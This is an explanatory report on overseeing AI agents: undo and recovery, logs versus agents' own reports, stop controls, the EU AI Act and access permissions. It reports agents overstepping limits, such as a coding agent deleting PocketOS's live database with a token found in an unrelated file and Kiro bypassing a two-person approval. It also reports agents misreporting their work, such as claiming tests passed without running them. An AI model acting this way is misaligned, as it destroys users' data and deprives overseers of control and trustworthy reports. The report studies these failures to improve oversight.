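- Who can restore it?
- What does restoring it cost in time, money or work?
- Until when is it possible?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent that wants it back must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

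### Undoing, compensating and apologizing

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, as when a user moves a newsletter back to the inbox after an inbox assistant has archived it. Compensation leaves the user in a different state that they accept as good enough. A user who cancels a car booking gets a refund, perhaps minus a fee, but may not find another car at that hour. An apology leaves the effects of the action in place, but it is often all the user can offer once a mistaken email has reached its recipient.

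External visibility, or whether people outside the user's control see the result, is separate from reversibility. A permanently deleted private note may be unrecoverable even though nobody else saw it. A user can quickly delete a public post about their trip, but people who read it will still know that the user is away.

| Action | Possible repair | Who can do it | Cost | Until when | Do others see it? |
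|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Undo | The user | A few seconds | No deadline | No |
| Move a message to the trash | Undo | The user | A few seconds | Until the trash empties | No |
| Permanently delete a message | Usually none | At best the mail provider | A support request | Depends on the provider's backups | No |
| Book the car | Compensate | The ride company | Perhaps a fee | Usually until the pick-up | Yes, the company and driver |
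| Move the nine o'clock call | Undo the calendar entry, apologize for the notice | The user and the colleague | A message and some goodwill | Until the colleague fills the slot | Yes |
| Send an email | Apologize | The user | Depends on the content | Any time, but it can't recall the email | Yes |

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools rated as changing something, 115 (57%) were rated irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The two sets of ratings were based partly on different assumptions about who might observe a change.

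The scale treats a message to an outsider as irreversible, but rates a change that triggers a notification by whether the change itself can be undone. Moving the nine o'clock call would therefore look fairly safe because the user can move it back, even though the notification is what affects the colleague. A designer can avoid this problem by recording visibility separately.

### When the same command is harmless or destructive

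Programmers save versions of their work in a system called Git. The command `git restore .` discards changes not yet saved in Git by replacing the edited files in a folder with the stored versions. This can destroy a week's work unless the programmer has a copy of the edits elsewhere, in which case recovering them takes a minute at most.

A rule that matches the command's text can't tell whether the command would discard unsaved edits, but the agent can check first. It can also save a copy before discarding anything, so that the command can be undone.

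Closing a browser tab is a more familiar example. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into several test pages, closed the tab and reopened it. An unsaved plain text box came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari. All three browsers lost text in an unsaved rich-text editor, the kind that many webmail sites use. When the page had saved every change locally, the text survived in all three. The researchers tested one version of each browser under somewhat different conditions, so the results can't be used to rank the browsers. But they show that an assistant can't tell from the words "close tab" whether it will lose a half-written email.

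### GoEX and the case for checking afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting agents act first and having people check the result. They argue that results are often easier to judge than proposed code or commands, but accept that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process instead.

Letting an agent act before the user has checked the action is risky, so "GoEX: Perspectives and Designs Towards a Runtime for Autonomous LLM Applications" proposes two safeguards. Where possible, the user can undo the action. Where that isn't possible, the system limits the worst that can happen ("damage confinement"), for example by letting an assistant read email but not send it.

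GoEX, software for running agents' actions, can undo an action in two ways. In the first, the model generates a reverse operation, such as deleting a message it has just posted. This takes few resources, but the model may get the reverse operation wrong. To reverse "send a message", for example, the delete command may also need to specify how many messages to remove. For files and databases, GoEX can first test the action and its reverse on a copy or a simplified stand-in.

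The second way is versioning, in which GoEX saves the earlier state or keeps a change provisional until the user accepts it. Versioning is more reliable but takes more storage and computing, and other users of a database may have to wait until the user decides. If a mail service has no dependable undo, Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy of each email before deleting it.

### Undo mechanisms and their limits

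A draft postpones the irreversible step. An email in the drafts folder hasn't been sent, so the user can still change or delete it. A preview shows the effects of an action before it happens. Neither helps a user who approves without reading, and an agent can't always preview a step whose details depend on the result of an earlier one.

Trash folders let users recover deleted items for a limited time. Gmail, for instance, normally empties its trash after 30 days. It can also hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, which is enough for a person who spots a mistake just after pressing "Send" but little help to someone whose assistant sends mail while they sleep. A delay of several hours would suit that user better, but the assistant would then need an exception for urgent messages.

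Coding agents take snapshots of files so that users can rewind. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent ones. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, according to Anthropic's documentation. Rewinding restores files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but generally not files changed by a shell command, so whether a user can undo an edit can depend on which tool the agent used. Checkpoints in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, last only for the current session and leave out files outside the working folder, according to its documentation.

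Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later change every time, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later change. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

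Rewinding a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on its environment, which may be permanent. If a user rewinds to a point before the agent booked a car, the booking still exists but is no longer in the agent's context, so the agent might book a second car. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses part of this problem by restoring the context and the environment together while keeping a memory of the earlier attempt, but this doesn't cancel a booking with an outside company.

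Databases offer a stricter mechanism, the transaction, which keeps a group of changes provisional until the software commits them. A rollback discards all the changes if it happens before the commit, but has no effect afterwards. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before it returned a result, so the agent could not roll the update back.

No single transaction can cover a mailbox, a calendar and a ride company. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a task that involves several services and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. In the airport example, it might cancel the car and then move the call back, and the colleague would get a second notice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and methods for reversing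 outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

### Delegation regret

Pochampally, An and Chen at Virginia Tech studied how people react when an agent takes an irreversible step without pausing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

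| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to give approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. Their trust was also significantly lower for the email than for any of the other four tasks except the schedule. The researchers had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but students were about as relaxed about it as about planning their week.

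Pochampally and colleagues use the term delegation regret for dissatisfaction with an agent that did competent work but took a step the user would not have authorized. All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without asking, although most thought its content was adequate or good. One wrote that "it did a good job with the information provided" but still thought sending without a check was risky.

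However, the task had told students to have the email sent, and one acknowledged asking for exactly that, so sending it was within the authorization, at least on an ordinary reading of the request. The student still wanted a last look in case a detail needed adding or removing. A user can therefore feel delegation regret even when the agent has not overreached. Students also felt regret over a step that was easy to undo. Eight were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule file in their folder.

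The study can't establish that irreversibility caused the reaction. Unlike the other tasks, sending an email is visible to another person and has social consequences. The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the others), which may explain some of the lost trust. The researchers labelled the assignment check irreversible too, but the agent only identified a file and submitted nothing, so comparing it with the email task is largely comparing advising with acting.

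Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent mail without a preview, so the result partly reflects one product's design. Still, the students' agreement is hard to dismiss, especially since they knew that no professor would receive the email. By contrast, the willingness of the models in DelegationBench to act hardly changed when other people would see the result.

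### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published accounts of the incident. The founder wrote before anyone knew whether the data had survived.

Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of data storage. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses but that also allowed deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy,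 though an explanation given after the fact is weak evidence of the cause.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

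On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's interface and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the recovery used.

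Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface and also delayed the deletion of backups, which protects customers even if the agent behaves no better.

The data was therefore recoverable, but only by Railway, and only after a weekend of work and uncertainty for PocketOS. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a person at another customer had removed the wrong volume with the same request. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked whether any backup survived, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't record a recovery. It is unknown whether Railway could have recovered that data too, but a user can't rely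 on a recovery that depends on the provider's efforts.

Users also cannot rely on agents to know what is recoverable. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database with 1,206 executive records, then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work", as he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025). SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its rollback feature now does not change databases unless the user includes the development database, and restoring a live one takes a separate procedure.

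### Whether easy undo makes prompts unnecessary

An agent doesn't need to ask before archiving a newsletter, because the user can restore it with one click. The same seems true of every action the user can undo.

Relying on undo assumes that the user notices the mistake while undo is still available. Suppose the assistant moves old mail to the trash. Restoring a message takes one minute, and dealing with the loss of one that matters takes 100 minutes. If the user notices 95% of the mistakes before the trash empties, the average mistake takes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 minutes to deal with, about six times as long as the undo alone. The missed 5% account for most of that time. They probably include the messages people need least often, such as a receipt for a tax return or a warranty for a boiler that hasn't broken yet.

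Railway's 48-hour window raises the same problem. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes, but if an agent deleted a little-used volume at five on a Friday afternoon, the window would close on Sunday, before anybody came back to work.

Undoing an action also gets harder as time passes, even when the snapshot survives. Patil and colleagues point out that delayed feedback lets more work accumulate on top of a mistake. A user who discovers after three weeks that an agent misfiled a set of invoices may have since paid some and sorted others. Restoring the old folder would erase that work, so somebody has to pick out the wrong changes by hand.

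A confirmation prompt might not have caught these mistakes either, because a person clearing out old mail in March may well approve the deletion of a receipt they will need in January. A longer recovery period helps them more. The assistant could archive messages instead of putting them in the trash. Or, shortly before the trash is permanently deleted, it could list the messages it put there and ask once about the whole batch.

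## Transparency: seeing what the agent does and stopping it

A user can stop or correct an agent only if they notice that something is wrong. A list of the messages an assistant put in the trash helps only if it is accurate. Its accuracy depends partly on whether the harness compiles the list from its own records or the model generates it from what remains in its context.

### Plans, live views, logs and reports

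An interface can show the agent's planned actions, its current actions, the system's record of its past actions and the agent's own account of them.

| Display | Where it comes from | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, before it acts | "Archive the newsletters, move the nine o'clock call, book a car" |
| Live view | The browser or harness, often with the model's commentary | The ride company's page, with 6:45 selected |
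| Log | The harness, as it executes each tool call | The time, tool, recipient and result of each call |
| Report | The model, after it acts | "Your inbox is clear and your car is booked" |

The harness adds a log entry whenever it executes a call, but the model generates the report like any other text, so the report may not match the log.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and reports from 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports have to leave out most actions because a complete report would be as long as the log.

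Agents sometimes report actions they didn't take, which is a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests passed after only searching the text of the test files, without running them. Another reported creating proposed change number 117, although the log contained no command that would have created it. The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the model that checked them agreed poorly with a human coder and tended to accept the agent's account.

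The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. So a report that matches the plan the user approved is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan.

If a user and an agent disagree about what happened, asking the agent again only produces another generated account. A record made outside the model can settle the matter, provided the agent can't edit it. But a harness may record only the agent's requests and the responses it received, which don't always show what happened. For example, if a ride company's server accepts a booking and the connection then fails, the log will show an error even though a car is on its way.

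Displays that describe actions in words can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant ordered food through Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft. The agent's step list showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. For purchases and messages, the best evidence is often in the service itself, in the cart, the receipt or the sent folder.

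### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied how agents depart from what their users expect. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft Research, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure, called MANDATE, and used a language model to find examples. It identified 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts. These are some of the categories:

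| Failure | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected course or an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Giving a false account of the actions taken | 10.3% |
| Doing work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the shares don't measure how common the failures are. People choose what to post, and they can't complain about a false report they believed. The communities also consisted largely of programmers and people who run their own models.

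Mittal and colleagues tested this by showing 73 experienced users written scenarios and asking which failures they had encountered themselves. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, yet 13 of the 16 people who rated that category had experienced it. The survey doesn't measure frequency per task either, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

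Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Bypassing a security control, for example, was rated among the most serious and among the harder to notice. However, participants were judging scenarios rather than trying to spot failures, and some may have considered a failure more serious because it could go unseen.

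### Do displays help people find errors?

Many products show what an agent does in several ways. GitHub Copilot's agent shows its actions, the tools it used and the files it changed. Google's Gemini links to web pages it used. Magentic-UI lists each step, saves screenshots and shows the browser live.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed, even though they all had access to the steps and screenshots.

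The second study replaced the long step list with three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable, even though a sensible sequence can still contain a mistaken step.

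The researchers then linked the requirements and assumptions to the full step list and tested this design against the original display. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful difference. With the new design, they found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

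A weakness in the new display may explain some of this confidence. The display put a green tick next to a requirement if it had been met according to the agent's own account. The ticks were based on the agent's claims but looked like independent checks.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is designed to help users check an agent's work themselves. It picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. An ordinary link often loses these settings, so a user who follows it may not see that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city. In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed for the tasks that participants completed correctly. However, it found only 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

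Coding agents also offer a change summary, usually a "diff" that marks which lines of a file were added or removed. Ordinary software generates the diff by comparing two versions of the file, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. But it covers only files, so it would miss an email the agent sent. The reader also has to recognise when a changed line is wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of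 5.

Visible failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but one success may be enough to make users less careful again.

### The cost of showing too much

The median coding session has 59 actions, so checking its log at ten seconds per action would take a user almost ten minutes. The user could do many errands themselves in that time. Zhang, Hwang and Nam examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were things like loading pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

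Live displays also divide users' attention. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) had trouble following the web page and the agent's commentary at the same time. An agent's displayed reasoning helps only if users can keep up with it, as Salerno and colleagues found. But users can miss what the agent does when the details are hidden. One participant in the 2025 study had left action previews off and didn't notice the agent adding four croissants to the cart.

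The display should therefore put consequences first and keep the full log one click away. For the inbox run, it could show "412 messages archived, one call moved, one colleague notified, $38 charged", with each figure linked to its log entries. The harness can count these from the log without using the model. A user who sees "one colleague notified" may catch a problem they could easily miss on line 230 of a step list.

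Such a summary still can't show what the agent failed to do. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted to know which information the agent had looked for and not found, and which choices it had made without asking. Most of this information has to come from the model, so the interface should label it as the agent's own account.

### What makes a stop control work

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users interrupted an agent when it clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Some specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent going against it. These users want to correct the agent and let it continue, so a product needs a way to pause or take over as well as a way to stop.

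Users have to be able to stop an agent from wherever they are. People often delegate a task so they can do something else, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to the computer. If a user can start an agent from a phone, they should be able to stop it from there.

The control also has to work outside the model. A typed "stop" is more text for the model unless the harness recognises it as a command. One Cursor user in the MANDATE data described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A harness can end such a loop by blocking further tool calls, whatever the model generates. A button is safer than a special word, because a frightened user may type something longer, as Yue did.

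Stopping can leave an action half finished. For example, if the assistant is moving the user to a later flight and is stopped after cancelling the old ticket but before buying the new one, the user has no flight. The harness should stop new actions at once, then list which actions have finished, which it cancelled and which are uncertain, such as an unanswered payment request. The user can then decide whether to complete the exchange or try to recover the old ticket.

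Some agents start sub-agents to work on parts of the task. Stopping only the main agent could leave a sub-agent sending invitations. The harness needs a list of every sub-agent and scheduled job so that one press stops them all. Disconnecting the mailbox is a useful backup, because the mail service will then refuse requests from any agent that used that connection.

Current products meet these conditions to different degrees:

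| Product | What the user can do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Press Escape to cancel the tool call in progress | Completed calls stay in effect |
| OpenAI's Operator | Take control of the browser | Taking over doesn't reverse an order already placed |
| Magentic-UI | Watch the browser live and take over at any point | The user has to be watching to catch a mistake as it happens |

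A stop button is useless if the damage happens before the user can press it. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that intervention is meaningful only if users know enough, see enough and have enough control to act before a small error becomes a serious one. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so only blocking the action or asking the user beforehand could have prevented it.

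### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
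- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The safe-state requirement addresses the half-finished flight change, since an immediate halt isn't always the safest one.

The article covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An assistant that clears its owner's inbox would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that filters job applications for an employer generally would.

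The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 14. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

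A company could provide every control on this list, and its overseers could still miss most errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover, rather than whether an approval button exists.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they must step in.

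Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each step, keeping track of the plan and following text that appears faster than they can read it. Over time, they lose some of the judgment and expertise these tasks require. If developers then train models on tired users' approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve.

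They propose that companies plant known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers catch them, have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and schedule breaks and regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays would help, but argue that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. They also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use with care, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions.

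There is strong evidence that people oversee agents poorly, but much weaker evidence that using agents makes them worse at it. Much of the weaker evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots and people's own accounts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain part of that gain, and a one-session study can't rule out a slow decline. But the gain is some evidence that feedback can improve oversight, which also supports the proposal to plant errors.

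Skill in the task itself did matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. If years of delegation eroded people's programming skills, their oversight would probably get worse too.

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that oversight doesn't have to depend on constant attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers also configured agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans before work began. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users faced than on how well users corrected them.

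Preventive limits, such as a mail connection that can't delete messages, work just as well when the user is tired. Mitchell and colleagues include such limits among their remedies, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the limits can replace human judgment. They can replace much of it for deletions and payments, where a rule can specify what is forbidden, but less of it for the nine o'clock call, where somebody still has to know the colleague well enough to see that Thursday was a bad choice.

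## Access and ownership: whose accounts, files and data

A mail connection that can't delete messages protects a tired user, but only if somebody chose that connection. The assistant's developer usually makes that choice, and it tends to stand because most people keep defaults. Whoever sets an access default also decides several other questions without asking the user.

| Question | One default, and what it decides | Another default, and what it decides |
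|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does the agent use? | The user's login, so every email and order looks like the user's own | Its own account, so records show what the agent did, and other companies can refuse it |
| What can it reach? | Everything the user can open, so it never has to stop for access | Chosen folders and apps, so a forgotten folder holds up the task |
| Who owns and sees what it makes? | The user's account, so files stay private but may vanish when an employee leaves | A shared company space, so files survive and colleagues can read the drafts |
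| How long does access last? | Until the user disconnects it, so a connection made for one trip may still work next year | Until the task ends, so the user has to reconnect for the next trip |
| Whose data comes along? | The whole mailbox, including everything other people wrote | Only messages that match the task, so the agent may miss a relevant one |

### Borrowing a login or having an identity

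An agent that works in a browser where the user has already signed in has the user's full access. A mail service, for example, receives the same requests as if the user had clicked. This is the quickest way to get a working assistant because nobody has to set up permissions. But the service can't hold the agent to stricter limits than the user, and its records attribute everything the agent does to the user. If the agent moves a call, the calendar shows that the user moved it.

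The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and limited rights, much as a company gives a new secretary an account and access to the manager's calendar. The calendar can then record that the agent moved the call, and the user can withdraw the agent's rights without changing their own. Amazon's agent Kiro could bypass a two-person approval rule because it had inherited an engineer's elevated access. If it had had its own identity, with only the rights needed to fix a bug, it probably couldn't have taken the service offline.

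An operating system can make the same distinction on a single computer. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs* describes an agent called Entrabot that runs in the background on a Mac. Its signed code gives it an identity distinct from other programs, and it keeps its credentials in the Mac's Keychain, which controls access for each program separately.

Giving an agent its own account takes work, because somebody has to create the account, decide its rights and remember to close it. Many consumer services don't offer accounts for assistants. A separate account also doesn't in itself limit an agent, since an agent with administrator rights on its own account can do as much damage as one that borrows a person's account.

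### Tokens, scopes and the billing case

Most connected assistants work in the user's account with only some of the user's rights. When the user presses "Allow" on a connection screen, the mail service issues an access token, a long string of characters that the assistant presents instead of a password. The service links the token to a list of permitted operations, called scopes. Gmail, for example, has separate scopes for reading mail and for sending it. The user can cancel the token without changing the password.

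Scopes are less useful when they don't separate permissions for different actions. The token that PocketOS's founder had created for managing web addresses also let its holder delete stored data, which can't be seen from the token's string of characters. A token usually works for whoever presents it, so an agent that finds one in an unrelated file can use it.

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Anthropic describes a case from its own use of Claude Code in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing in a cloud account. Claude chose a role, a ready-made bundle of rights, that gave full administrative control over the account. Auto mode's reviewer caught the mismatch.

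The administrator role would have let its recipient read the bills, so a quick test would have found nothing wrong. Granting too little access soon produces an error message, but granting too much causes no problem until somebody misuses the access or makes a mistake. An agent trying to finish its task therefore gets plenty of feedback about granting too little access and almost none about granting too much.

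The reviewer could easily tell that the administrator role went beyond the request because the request contained the words "read-only" and "billing". The role would have been harder to fault if the user had written "give the accountant whatever she needs". A firmer safeguard is to give the agent an identity that can't grant administrator rights. Anthropic published this case as one of three that its reviewer stopped, so it is evidence that agents make this mistake, but not of how often.

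Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A weather app's developer knows before anyone installs it that it will need the user's location, but an inbox assistant may need a passport number one day and a school's address the next. The assistant's developer can either grant it broad access at the start or have it ask each time, and asking each time brings back approval fatigue.

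### Folder access on Windows and the Mac

In Agent Workspace, an experimental feature of Windows 11, an agent runs under its own Windows account, but the separate account did not determine which of the user's folders the agent could open. According to *Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), Microsoft ended default folder access in late 2025 after a public backlash and began asking for consent instead.

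On a Mac, an agent usually runs as an app under the user's own account, and macOS limits what the app can access. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop and iCloud Drive. macOS 27 is stricter about data that belongs to another developer's app. It refuses access without showing a prompt, and the user has to find the entry in the settings to allow it (Crosley, *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*).

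A permission called Full Disk Access bypasses most of these protections. An app that has it can read, delete or send out files at any time without the user knowing (Bonnett, 2026, *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access*). In October 2026 Apple announced that users would have to take very explicit action to grant this access, explaining that the permission exists for backup apps and that its risks will grow as agents become more capable. The plan had no date or details (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

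The announcement followed an argument about Meta's agent Muse. A journalist insisted that he hadn't given Muse Full Disk Access, although it had read his messages. A developer replied that apps on macOS can't read messages without it. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, concludes that the journalist had either forgotten turning it on or not understood what he was doing. If so, he had granted access, but his consent was hardly informed.

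Tsai, who develops Mac apps, doubted that a scarier warning would help. People install an assistant like Muse to find things in their mail, and at the time they could share either everything or nothing. Tsai's own spam filter needs access to the user's mail but not to their messages or browsing history.

Apple addressed much of this objection on 16 November with a test version of macOS 27.3. On the new screens, the default button is "Choose Folders", and to grant everything the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each kind of data separately and enter a password (Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*). Permission to control other apps is also narrower, so a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Users can also make an app ask every time, and an indicator appears while one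 app controls another (Apple's notice, quoted in Tsai, 2026, *System & App Protection Override*).

By 6 December the new controls had reached a third test version. Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* that this version's prompts show how many emails or messages an app could access.

This default is better than the old one because users who don't know what to choose end up sharing less. But apps that already have Full Disk Access, including agents, keep it. There is no read-only option, so a user who wants an agent to find a contract must also let it change the contract. Apps also can't tell the system which folders they need. Apple advises users who aren't sure what to choose to contact the app's developer, but few people will do that while setting up an assistant.

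Years of granting apps broad access may also have taught people to agree to such requests. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, rejects the idea that Full Disk Access is only for backups, having found it switched on for launchers, a news reader and a football game. Fairness is also a concern. Tsai quotes the writer Nick Heer, who expects Apple to exempt its own assistant, Siri, from the permission requests that competing products must make.

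### Predicting what a user would share

If nobody can list in advance what an agent will need access to, software might learn to answer permission requests for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with a survey of 205 people in the United States. Participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about written scenarios. They could let it always share an item, share it once and ask next time, refuse once and ask next time, or never share it.

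| What shaped the decision | Example |
|---|---|
| The subject of the task | People chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests and 22% of financial ones |
| The tool involved | For travel, they chose it for 44% of calendar requests but 18% of requests involving cloud storage, which held passport scans and visa records |
| The kind of data | They withheld a child's name in 65% of requests and passport information in 54% |
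| Whether the data seemed necessary | They shared unnecessary data in 78% of cases when they thought the task needed it, and in 38% when they didn't |

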